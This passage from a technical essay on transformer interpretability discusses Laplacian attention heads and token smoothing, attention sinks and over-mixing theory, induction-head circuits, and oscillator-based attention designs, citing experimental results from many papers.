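If smoothing were only a defect, a transformer that smooths its tokens more should perform worse. Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, found the opposite. They replaced some or all of the attention heads with *Laplacian heads*, which need no additional parameters. Where an ordinary head returns a weighted average, a Laplacian head returns the difference between a token and that average. If M is the head's OV matrix, it adds

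M(xᵢ − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ)

to the residual stream, leaving out normalisation. When M is minus the identity, this moves each token towards the tokens it attends to. It is the same motion that Geshkovski and colleagues derived for rescaled tokens in their theorem on polytopes. When M is the identity, it pushes the token away from them. Training is free to choose either.

| Task | Ordinary heads | All heads Laplacian | Best mixture tested |
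|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 75.12% | 77.04% | 77.04% (12 of 12) |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 81.45% | 82.32% | 82.73% (3 of 12) |
| ImageNet after training without labels, accuracy | 72.08% | 72.94% | 73.34% (3 of 6) |
| ADE20K image segmentation, overlap score | 30.27% | 30.04% | 32.11% (3 of 6) |
| Text, 1.45 billion parameters, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.6850 | 0.6790 | 0.6790 (15 of 15) |

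The gain on text is less than 1%, but it also appeared in models with 135 and 477 million parameters. It was larger in the bigger models. In the ImageNet classifiers, adding Laplacian heads made the cosine similarity between tokens rise more steeply with depth. In the language models, the states within a text spread over fewer directions, even with the mean state subtracted, so a shared vector cannot explain the change.

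In the language models, states that preceded the same next token became more similar relative to the rest and stayed apart from states that preceded different tokens, so the tokens did not all merge. This clustering is useful because the model has to make the same prediction for every member of a group. The training objective explains these groups better than attraction between particles does, because an attraction that ignored the next token would also pull together states that need to stay apart.

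Zhang and Papyan based the design of their Laplacian heads partly on heat diffusion, a dynamical system that evens out differences between connected points, and expected the heads to increase smoothing. The idea led to both a new kind of head and a correct prediction, unlike most of the work on trained models. It is less clear that smoothing caused the gains. On ImageNet, smoothing kept increasing as they added Laplacian heads, but accuracy was highest when only 3 of the 12 heads were Laplacian. The heads also give the model a direct way to use the difference between a token and its context, which might help even without smoothing. One could test this by training Laplacian heads that can only push tokens apart. If they performed just as well, smoothing would not explain the improvement.

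## Attention sinks as a test of the collapse theory

Zhang and Papyan's Laplacian heads improved models while making token states more alike. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that deep models also need protection from token states becoming too alike, and that the *attention sink* provides it. A sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention while contributing little content. In many models, every text starts with the same meaningless marker, and the sink usually forms there.

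### Counting sinks

The standard measure is the *sink rate*, the share of a model's heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average:

sink rate = (1/(LH)) Σ 1[(1/T) Σᵢ Aᵢ₁ > 0.3]

The outer sum runs over all H heads in each of L layers, T is the number of tokens, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In a 64-token text, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens gives the first token about 7% of it on average, so 30% is well above what the causal mask alone would produce.

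The sink rate misses heads that split their sink between several tokens, as *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out. It also ignores value vectors. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes heads that use a sink to add almost nothing from heads that use it to send the same vector to many tokens. The two kinds of head can have attention weights that look identical, but the second kind would make the tokens more alike.

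### Why a deep model might need idle heads

Barbero and colleagues use the term *over-mixing* for the excessive averaging behind over-smoothing and rank collapse. They connect it to *over-squashing*, in which a token's fixed-size state has to hold so much that it loses information about particular earlier tokens.

A model could slow the mixing by leaving some heads idle. Softmax weights add up to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing, but it can put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. The head then leaves each token's state in the residual stream almost unchanged. The first token suits this purpose because, under a causal mask, it is the only one that every token can attend to.

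### The sensitivity bound

To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much the final state of token j changes when the starting state of token i changes slightly. The change can take many routes. It might pass from i to a third token in one layer and on to j in a later one, or wait in the residual stream for several layers. For a step from token a to token b, let

w_ba = Σₕ Aₕ,ba, plus 1 if a and b are the same token,

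where Aₕ,ba is the attention that b pays to a in head h. The extra 1 represents the residual path. The bound multiplies these weights along each route of L steps and adds up the routes:

‖∂xⱼ(L)/∂xᵢ(0)‖ ≤ C^L · Σ over routes from i to j of (w · w · … · w)

The constant C accounts for how much the weight matrices and feed-forward blocks can amplify a change. The derivation leaves out normalisation and treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change them.

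In this example, a model with one head per layer reads a marker followed by two words. Each word puts a share s of its attention on the marker and divides the rest evenly among the words it can attend to, including itself. The table gives the sum over routes from the first word to the second, without the factor C^L.

| Share on the marker | 2 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 17 million |
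| 0.9 | 0.11 | 6.6 |

The sink lowers the sum 16-fold in two layers and about 2.5-million-fold in 24, so deeper models should have more to gain from sinks.

However, the sum over routes from *all* starting tokens is (H + 1)^L with or without a sink, because each head's weights add up to one. A sink only shifts this total towards routes that start at the first token, which is harmless if that token is the same marker in every text. The total grows with the number of heads and layers, so Barbero and colleagues predict stronger sinks in larger models. They also predict stronger sinks after training on longer contexts, but this doesn't follow from the bound alone. A longer text leaves the total unchanged, so the average influence allowed per starting token falls. The prediction needs a separate argument from earlier work, which they cite, that softmax attention becomes flatter as the number of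 tokens grows.

An upper bound also can't show that a model without sinks would be too sensitive, because the true sensitivity may be far below the bound. Such bounds originated in research on graph neural networks. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* explains, researchers in that field use them to show that some nodes have too little influence on others. An upper bound is better suited to that purpose.

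The bound counts routes and does not use the clustering theorems. Karagodin and colleagues' theorem assumes that the value matrix is the identity. In that setting, a sink would even speed up the collapse, because tokens move towards whatever they attend to. A sink can slow mixing only if the value matrix maps the first token's state to nearly zero, which the identity cannot do.

### Tests in Gemma, Llama and small models

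Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and ran both versions through Gemma 7B. When they removed the marker at the start of the input, the change spread much further through the other tokens' states. Removing the marker also made the attention patterns smoother, and in long addition problems it left the final token states closer to their average.

These results match the theory, but removing the marker may disrupt the model in other ways. The researchers also trained small models of about 120 million parameters. In one that always had a marker in first position during training, removing it cut the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% but raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Without the marker, that model could barely predict text, so changes in its token states would be little evidence about mixing in a working model.

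They tested the prediction about size on the Llama 3.1 family, using 170 texts cut to 64 tokens and a stricter threshold of 80% of a head's attention.

| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Heads above the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

The last figure is a share of heads, although the paper's introduction describes it as almost 80% of the *attention*. The prediction held, but the three models differ in depth, width and number of heads, so their results cannot show which difference matters.

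The evidence on context length is conflicting. In Barbero and colleagues' small models, sinks were almost absent after training on contexts of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer ones, while validation losses stayed similar. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models and varied which positions in the text counted towards the training loss.

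| Positions counted | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

The first three rows could mean that the sink rate had already levelled off. The last three are a bigger problem for the theory, because the models in those rows were trained only on predictions with at least a thousand tokens of context, where over-mixing should be worst, and they had the fewest sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough to predict the next word.

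### Heads that wait for a trigger

One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker. Barbero and colleagues compare this to an if-else statement. Among the value vectors they measured, the apostrophe's was the longest and the marker's the shortest, so the head makes a large update when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

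This head also suggests a simpler reason for sinks: a head often has nothing useful to add. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding words at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any single softmax layer that solves it almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. If the layer attended to ordinary words there instead, their values would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero, and it could not then output their average at the trigger. A layer with ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one, can solve the same task without a sink.

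This proof works for one layer, where repeated mixing cannot occur. Idle heads may still reduce mixing in a deep model, but that could be a side effect.

Over-mixing also does not explain why heads attend to the first token in particular. A head in which each token attends only to itself would stop the exchange of information just as well. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) found in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* that 0.6% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B put at least 40% of their attention on this *diagonal* pattern. They argue that sinks are more common because they need smaller weights. If all token states are at right angles to one another, a QK matrix of rank one can make every token attend to the first, while the diagonal pattern needs a separate direction for each token. For 1,000 tokens, the training penalty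 on large weights would be about 32 times higher for the diagonal pattern.

### How a model builds a sink

The over-mixing theory gives a reason for sinks but doesn't explain how a model produces them. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces how a sink forms in the smallest GPT-2 model. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token and a learned constant, the query bias, to each query. The first feed-forward block turns the first position's vector into a state with very large values in three coordinates. In later layers, the key weights for those coordinates align with the query bias, so the first token gets a high attention score no matter which token is attending.

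| Change to the model | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Query biases set to zero | 25.1% |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 1.7% |
| First token's word embedding set to zero | 56.1% |
| Key weights set to zero for the three coordinates | 36.7% |
| Key weights set to zero for three random coordinates | 56.3% |

The controls make this strong evidence that the first word's position, rather than its identity, produces the sink. Other models form sinks without query biases or learned position vectors, so this mechanism is not universal. The researchers say that they explain how the sink arises in GPT-2, not why.

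Very large values like these, called *massive activations*, also matter in newer models. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented them from forming on the first token of Llama 3 8B, the sink rate fell from 85–100% to zero. But models can learn to form sinks without them. Sun and colleagues trained models with other kinds of normalisation. This reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to between 92 and 520, but the sink rate stayed between 42% and 61%.

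Whether sinks form also depends on the scoring function. *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (Bismuth, 2026) studied GRIT, a *graph transformer*, which applies attention to the nodes of a graph. GRIT's scores level off when a node's state becomes very long. On small molecules, an average of 9% of heads in GRIT's most affected layer shared a sink. Replacing the score with an ordinary dot product raised this to 68%. GRIT also formed fewer sinks when trained on larger graphs, the reverse of the trend that Barbero and colleagues predict for text. Yet these ten-layer models showed little over-smoothing, so GRIT evidently did not need sinks to prevent it.

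### Do models without sinks collapse?

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's state. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. A 48-layer model also predicted text better with gates than without them. If sinks were the only protection against collapse, these models should have performed worse.

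But a gate near zero, like a sink, stops the head from adding anything. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so it could not close, attention on the first token returned to 45.1%. This is good evidence that models need some way to switch heads off, but it does not show whether they need it to prevent collapse or because heads often have nothing to add.

Sun and colleagues' long-context models are harder for the theory to explain. They had no gates and few sinks, yet some predicted text as well as the standard model. Perhaps they limited mixing in other ways, such as by attending mostly to nearby tokens.

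Removing the attention sinks from Llama 3 8B raised the entropy, but this does not settle the question, because the increase mostly reflects the first token's shorter state vector rather than how similar the other tokens are.

The best evidence for over-mixing comes from Súkeník and colleagues. In Llama 3 8B and three other models, they replaced each head's attention with uniform attention and computed the effect of a single step. This made token states considerably more similar than the head's own attention did. They also proved that a suitable OV matrix can reverse this effect, but few trained heads met their condition for it. Heads that could not concentrate their attention or stay inactive would therefore probably make token states more similar. The calculation scales up each head's output to the size of the token states and omits the feed-forward blocks, so it cannot show that a complete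 model would collapse.

Qiu and colleagues have released their sink-free models, so researchers could test this by forcing the gates open and measuring the cosine similarity between token states at each layer, leaving out the first token and subtracting the mean state. If the states became nearly identical before the predictions failed, over-mixing would be the likely cause of the failure.

### Judging the explanation by the four tests

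Researchers had described sinks as early as 2019, so the theory explained their existence after the fact. Its new prediction was that sinks would increase with model size, and they did in Llama 3.1. Over-mixing is not the only possible explanation for this increase, because larger models might also have more specialised heads that are idle more often. The prediction about context length held in small models but not at 7 billion parameters.

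When the causal mask is taken into account, the theory correctly predicts that sinks form at the first position. It does not predict which heads will have them or explain why they are concentrated in the middle layers.

The interventions are clearer evidence that models need idle heads than that they need to prevent collapse. Removing the marker from Gemma had the predicted effect but may have damaged the model, and gating replaces one way of turning heads off with another.

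The collapse theory gives a reason to expect more sinks in deeper models, which a map of the attention weights does not. It adds less to the simpler account that sinks appear in heads that have nothing to add. That account already explains the apostrophe head, the small value vectors and the effect of gates, without the sensitivity bound or a theorem about collapse.

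## Comparison with learned circuits

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is easy to explain because we know what it detects and what it adds in response. Researchers have explained longer computations in the same terms. The best-studied one depends on the *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. This computation is a fair test for the dynamical views because attention can do it without feed-forward blocks.

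### How an induction head copies

If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, B is a good guess for the next token. For example, "Potter" is a good guess after a second "Harry". A transformer can make this prediction with two attention heads in different layers.

1. In the earlier layer, a *previous-token head* makes each token attend to the one before it. At B, the head attends to A and writes "preceded by A" into B's state.
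2. In the later layer, the second A produces a query for tokens preceded by A. B's key matches this query, so the second A attends to B.
3. The later head's OV matrix takes the identity of B and writes it into the state of the second A, in a form that makes the model predict B.

The later head is the induction head. It could not find B without the earlier head, because B need not resemble A. Elhage and colleagues call this *K-composition*, because one head's output becomes part of another head's keys. They also found that when the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token and does nothing, like the idle heads behind attention sinks.

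### Evidence that models use these heads

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks. They multiplied weight matrices to show that these heads read the output of a previous-token head. They then gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowledge of language could not help. The heads still attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, as the explanation predicted.

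They also devised an eigenvalue test for copying. Multiplying a head's OV matrix by the matrices that turn tokens into states and states into predictions gives a map of how attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token. If a head copies, tokens mostly raise their own scores and the map has mainly positive eigenvalues, whereas random weights give as many negative as positive ones. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues, both in this map and in the corresponding one for matching. Elhage and colleagues point out that the test can mislead. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 2) and (−1, −0.5) has eigenvalues of about 2.28 and 0.22, yet the second token lowers its own score.

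Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed within a short period, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, which the researchers measured by comparing prediction errors at the 50th and 500th tokens.

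To test whether the heads caused this improvement, researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token, which removed the need for a previous-token head. One-layer models then also learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as stronger evidence than ablation, because removing a head after training shows only that the trained model needs it.

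Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from the text in the prompt. They rated their evidence for large models as only correlational, and later work supports a narrower claim. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 models on tasks with ten worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy depended mainly on *function-vector heads*, whose output encodes the task, such as "give the opposite". In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads usually mattered more.

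Induction heads almost certainly copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) added a dedicated copying mechanism to models with 1.7 billion parameters. These models formed 4 induction heads instead of the usual 13 to 15 and copied random sequences better. Apparently, models form fewer induction heads during training when another mechanism does the copying.

### Tracing attention scores to features

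An attention score is one number, but researchers can now split it into parts with recognisable meanings. They first write each token state as a sum of *features*, directions that stand for something such as "this is a first name". A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for this purpose, finds the directions and keeps the number of active features low. If feature a has direction fₐ and strength zₐ, the score becomes

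xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ = Σₐ Σ_b zₐ(i) z_b(j) · fₐᵀ(QᵀK)f_b + remainder

Each term is the joint contribution of one feature of the attending token and one feature of the attended token. The remainder contains constant terms and anything the features don't capture.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model follows with "Sally". In earlier heads, a "first name" feature on "Sally" interacts with a "title before a name" feature on "Aunt", which adds the information that "Sally" follows "Aunt" to the "Sally" position. In later heads, the query from the second "Aunt" matches keys for names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant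 heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found a looser form of induction in the same model. In a poem, the word "gleam" attended to the line break after "dream". The query contained a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key contained one for a line break after an "ee" sound. Although this match was only approximate, the OV matrix copied the line break, exactly as in literal induction.

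These explanations can show what a model has learned, unlike an exact rewriting of the attention formula. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) compared Pythia heads at the start and end of training and found that fewer components generally accounted for their attention at the end.

The method of Kamath and colleagues also has limits. It explains individual scores, but the softmax makes the attention each token receives depend on the scores of all tokens. A head may attend to one token because another scored low, and the method does not find such cases automatically.

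### The same head as a dynamical system

A simplified induction head shows how these findings relate to the clustering theorems. The following example is an illustration rather than a measurement of a trained model. Divide each token state into three separate blocks of equal size:

x = (c, p, o)

The first block, c, holds the current token, p holds the previous token, and o holds the prediction. A previous-token head has already filled p. The induction head compares the current token of the attending state with the previous token of the attended state, then copies the attended token into the output block:

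score of j for i = cᵢ · pⱼ, and V(c, p, o) = (0, 0, c)

If the text is A B C A and the token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the second token's state is (B, A, 0) and the last token's is (A, C, 0). For the last token, the second token scores 1 and the others score 0. At β = 8, the second token therefore gets 99.9% of the attention, and the last token's output block becomes almost exactly B. At β = 1, the second token gets only 48%.

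This head's QK matrix links the current-token block to the previous-token block, but not the reverse. Every non-zero entry has a zero in the transposed position, so the symmetry score is exactly 0. A decoder can therefore have a low score and still contain heads that have learned a precise rule.

All eigenvalues of the value matrix V are zero too. V reads only from the current-token block and writes only to the output block, so V² = 0. If Vx = λx for some non-zero x, then λ²x = V²x = 0, so λ = 0.

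By contrast, the head fully passes the eigenvalue test for copying when the test is applied to the token-to-token map. The model places a token's vector in the current-token block, V moves it to the output block, and the final matrix compares it with every token's vector. Each token therefore adds 1 to its own score and 0 to all others, so the map is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1.

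Both calculations are correct. Eigenvalues relate a matrix's input to its output in the same coordinates. In the residual stream, B enters in one block of coordinates and leaves in another, but the token-to-token map expresses both input and output in terms of tokens, so they can be compared.

### What the spectrum of V misses

Geshkovski and colleagues' theorem on parallel hyperplanes requires a positive leading eigenvalue, so it does not apply to the idealised head. The two-cluster conjecture for masked attention does not apply either.

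One can still work out what repeated copies of this head would do without normalisation. The first two blocks never change, so the scores and attention weights stay constant. The output block of token i grows at the constant rate Σⱼ Aᵢⱼcⱼ. Tokens therefore keep their identities and become alike only in what they predict, if they attend to the same content. Which token they copy depends entirely on the QK matrix, unlike the end point in the masked theorem with an identity value matrix. (With normalisation, the growing output block would gradually crowd out the other two and weaken the match.)

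The spectrum of V doesn't reflect the copying because eigenvalues describe the effect of applying a matrix many times, and copying takes one step. Suppose V also writes 1% of the output block back into the current-token block. The non-zero eigenvalues become 0.1 and −0.1, which describe a weak loop between the two blocks. The copying is still ten times stronger than the magnitude of either eigenvalue. Researchers could check for this in trained heads by comparing the largest eigenvalue of the OV matrix with its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. If the eigenvalue is much smaller, the spectrum is a poor guide to what the head does in a single layer.

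The result depends on the model representing tokens and predictions in different directions. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to read predictions from the final state. A GPT-2 head that copies B directly into the prediction must therefore write B in the directions that represent B as an input. V then has positive eigenvalues, and the second A does move towards B, as the particle view would suggest. Pythia uses separate matrices, which makes it easier for the blocks to stay apart. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that Luger and colleagues found at least resemble the three blocks: "current token is X", "token after X" and "say X". But distinct features can overlap, so this does not show that the relevant eigenvalues are close to zero.

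Some of the symmetry returns when one combines the two heads. The previous-token head has a matrix V₁ that moves the current-token block into the previous-token block. If token k comes just before token j, its contribution to the induction head's score is

xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)V₁xₖ = cᵢ · cₖ

The combined matrix QᵀKV₁ is symmetric and its non-zero eigenvalues are positive, which agrees with the positive eigenvalues that Elhage and colleagues measured for matching. So the second A is matched to a token like itself, as in the particle model. But the match involves two layers, and the head then copies the neighbour of the matching token. Nunley found that synchronisation lacks this copying step, so copying is a natural test for models built from oscillators.

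### Memories stored in the weights

The best case for the dynamical side comes from associative memory. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, treat a weight matrix as a store of pairs:

W = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

If the vectors within each set have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, uᵢᵀWvⱼ equals αᵢⱼ, the strength of the association between uᵢ and vⱼ. In an induction head, the QK matrix can store the pair "A" and "preceded by A" for every token A, and the OV matrix can store the pair "B" and "predict B". The three-block example is a simplified version of this construction that uses separate blocks instead of many nearly perpendicular directions.

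Wang and Sato build on work by Bietti and colleagues, who showed in theory and experiments that training a small transformer can produce such matrices. Bietti's group used artificial texts that followed fixed probabilities for which token comes next, except that certain trigger tokens always had the same successor within a text. That successor could differ between texts, so the model had to retrieve it from earlier in the text. The model learned the general probabilities quickly and developed the induction head more slowly.

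Wang and Sato used this theory to predict how the previous-token head depends on the way a model represents position. With absolute positions, where each place in the text has its own vector, the strength of the learned link from position t to position t − 1 is proportional to 1/t, so the head should miss patterns late in a text. With relative positions, the link is equally strong everywhere. In their experiments, the model with relative positions handled sequences on which the model with absolute positions failed.

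They also derived which successor the model predicts when the same trigger has had two different ones. If neither pair occurred in training and the first successor is at position 10, their idealised transformer with relative positions predicts the second successor only if it appears by position 14. The first layer spreads some attention over all earlier tokens, so the label "preceded by the trigger" gets weaker later in the text. A trained model with sharper attention would have a different cutoff, but the calculation shows how precise a prediction can be when a theory specifies each matrix.

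The modern Hopfield reading of attention places the memory in the keys of the current text, whereas Bietti and colleagues describe associations stored in the weights, which stay the same for every text. The original 1982 Hopfield network is closer to the second view because its energy depends on a matrix, Σᵢ mᵢmᵢᵀ, that pairs each pattern with itself.

An induction head uses both kinds of memory. Its weights store the general rule that "A" should match "preceded by A", while the context shows that B followed A in this text. The Hopfield energy can describe how the query selects B's key, but not why that key contains information about A or why the head copies B.

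Weight memories do well on the tests of prediction and location, at least in small transformers with artificial text. But the model reads each memory once per layer, with no energy that decreases or state that converges. Bietti and colleagues studied the dynamics of training, so the success of weight memories does not show that it is useful to treat a pass through the layers as a dynamical system.

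### What the dynamical views leave out

Even the idealised induction head needs composition between two layers. In real models, composition can make the attended word almost irrelevant. Luger and colleagues found a head in which "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had moved information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity into the state of that "a". The later head responded to the mismatch between the countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

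The particle equations allow earlier attention to change later scores, so they do not rule out composition. But the clustering theorems mostly describe how particles move when similar weights act on them repeatedly, rather than how one head prepares information for another. Sharing weights does not necessarily make such circuits less important. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that models that repeat a block of layers relied more on induction heads.

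Heads also have very different roles. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three groups of heads that together complete abstract patterns. The first converts tokens into symbols based on the relations between them, the second performs induction on the symbols, and the third retrieves the token for the predicted symbol. Even a single head can do several unrelated things. Luger and colleagues found one that links the two halves of a year, the parts of a long word, and separate line breaks.

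Some heads also reverse the rule that similar tokens attract attention. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 test sentences that listed four cities from a country and one from elsewhere, followed by the country's name. In one such head, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities in 98% of the sentences. Countries and their cities had similar token states, with an average cosine of 0.17, but applying the head's query and key matrices changed the average to −0.47.

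A particle model can represent such a head by giving the QK matrix negative eigenvalues, and Kamath and colleagues observed something close to this. The QK eigenvalues were mostly positive in heads that attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the colour fitted, and mostly negative in heads that attended from "red" to "banana" because it did not. This gives some support to reading spectra from trained weights, but the researchers noticed the pattern after feature analysis had identified the heads, so it is not yet a way to find them.

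Feed-forward blocks are harder to explain than attention under either approach. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that the model attended to the right option partly because that option carried a "correct answer" feature. Moving the feature to another option changed the model's answer. They could not fully trace how the model computed the feature, because part of the path ran through terms that their features did not explain. Circuit analysis is therefore incomplete here too, but it can at least describe the features that attention uses, while most of the particle equations omit feed-forward blocks.

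Word order is another gap. Without a mask or position information, reordering the tokens only reorders the results, so no head can pick out the previous token. Most current models encode position in the queries and keys rather than in the residual stream, as Zhang and colleagues note, so someone who follows only the token states would not see it directly. A causal mask can partly replace position information. Wang and Sato built an induction head without position encoding, but it needed three layers instead of two.

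### Must a general law name the parts?

A defender of the dynamical views can reply that a macroscopic law need not refer to individual heads, so a clustering theorem should not be expected to identify an induction head. One can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, and Ross defended explanations of this kind.

The positions of induction heads do vary between models. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) trained the same architecture, with 144 heads, from three random seeds. Induction heads formed at 12 different positions, and no two runs shared a position. When all three runs started from the same model already trained on English, the average overlap was 83%. An induction head's position can thus be an accident of how training began, and a map of one model's heads may be useless for another.

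The runs do, though, share a mechanism for matching and copying, which is as general as clustering and much more informative about the model's predictions. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the sudden appearance of induction heads could connect individual circuits with the large-scale laws of learning. Their experiment with modified keys shows how this connection can work. Because they knew that an induction head needs information about the previous token, they could change when the whole model improved. This experiment could not have come from the clustering theorems, which take the weights as given.

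Defenders of the reformulations could make a better case from how heads compensate for one another. To stop the copying of "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention, probably because later heads otherwise took over the copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found a similar pattern during the training of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, where some induction heads grew stronger as others weakened.

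A list of heads does not explain why their total effect is so stable. Researchers could switch off different sets of copying heads and check whether later layers bring the last token's state back to nearly the same place each time. If the layers do, and a dynamical theory predicted how quickly, the theory would help explain this stability, which circuit analysts have so far mostly had to allow for without explaining.

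## Models built as oscillators or energy minimisers

Several groups have built models whose attention layers are designed to follow a particle equation or descend an energy. Ordinary transformers were not designed to do either, and after training they mostly don't. In the purpose-built models, the mathematics describes the layer exactly, but researchers still need to test whether it helps anyone understand what the trained model computes.

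### A classifier with leader words

*Clustering in Pure-Attention Hardmax Transformers and its Role in Sentiment Analysis* (Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua, 2024) presents a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It uses *hardmax* attention, the limit of softmax as β goes to infinity, so each token attends only to the highest-scoring token, or equally to all tokens that tie for the highest score. In every layer, each token moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the tokens it attends to. The QK matrix is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, the value matrix is a multiple of the identity, and there is no feed-forward block.

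A token is a *leader* if it attends only to itself at some layer. Alcalde and colleagues proved that each leader reaches a corner of a convex polytope after finitely many layers. Every other token converges to one of these corners or to one of a few other points on the polytope's boundary. These clusters never merge, so the model has no metastable states.

In the earlier theorem on leaders, a token led because it was at the edge of the group, regardless of its meaning. Here, training also determines where each word starts, so it can place important words at the edge. After the last layer, the model averages the token states and classifies the review by which side of a dividing line the average falls on. *Clustering in pure-attention hardmax transformers and its role in sentiment analysis*, a summary from the researchers' group, FAU DCN-AvH, plots two reviews passing through the eight layers.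 The leaders are meaningful words, and most other words gather around them.

Words with little meaning still affect the verdict, even though Alcalde and colleagues conclude that attention filters them out. In an example with one coordinate, "superb" starts at 2, "slow" starts at −1, and three filler words start near zero. If the filler words start just to the right of zero, they join "superb" and the average ends near 1.4. If they start just to the left, they join "slow" and the average ends near −0.4. The filler words lose their own content but decide the verdict by adding weight to the leader they join.

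Anyone can follow such a verdict from start to finish, which is impossible with most language models. But a classifier that adds up fixed scores for each word is even easier to follow, so the clustering is worthwhile only if it makes the verdicts more accurate. *Exact Sequence Interpolation with Transformers* (2025) extends the theory of hardmax attention and combines it with feed-forward layers, but to construct weights in proofs rather than to interpret trained ones.

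### Neurons that synchronise

In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), Miyato and colleagues replaced ordinary artificial neurons with oscillators. Their design, AKOrN, represents each neuron by a vector of length 1 with only a few components. Repeated updates push connected neurons to point in the same or opposite directions, depending on learned connections, which can be attention weights. The researchers compare this to *binding* in neuroscience, in which the brain links features that belong together, and describe it as a form of clustering.

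The directions of the neurons could therefore show which parts of an input a trained model groups together, but not why, because that depends on the learned connections. Much can also depend on the rest of the network. For example, *Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (2026) reports difficulty training the original design on a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, so it uses a modified version built around a transformer without normalisation layers. Knowing that the state consists of oscillators reveals little about what such a transformer has learned.

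### Attention for oscillator hardware

Pasqualetti and Guo (2026), in *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks*, designed a form of attention that physical oscillators, such as electrical circuits, could compute. Each position j has an *anchor* rⱼ, a direction that the model learns in training and then keeps fixed. Each token i has a free oscillator zᵢ, which the anchors pull with positive strengths wᵢⱼ that depend on the contents of tokens i and j:

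zᵢ′ = P_zᵢ[hᵢ], where hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ

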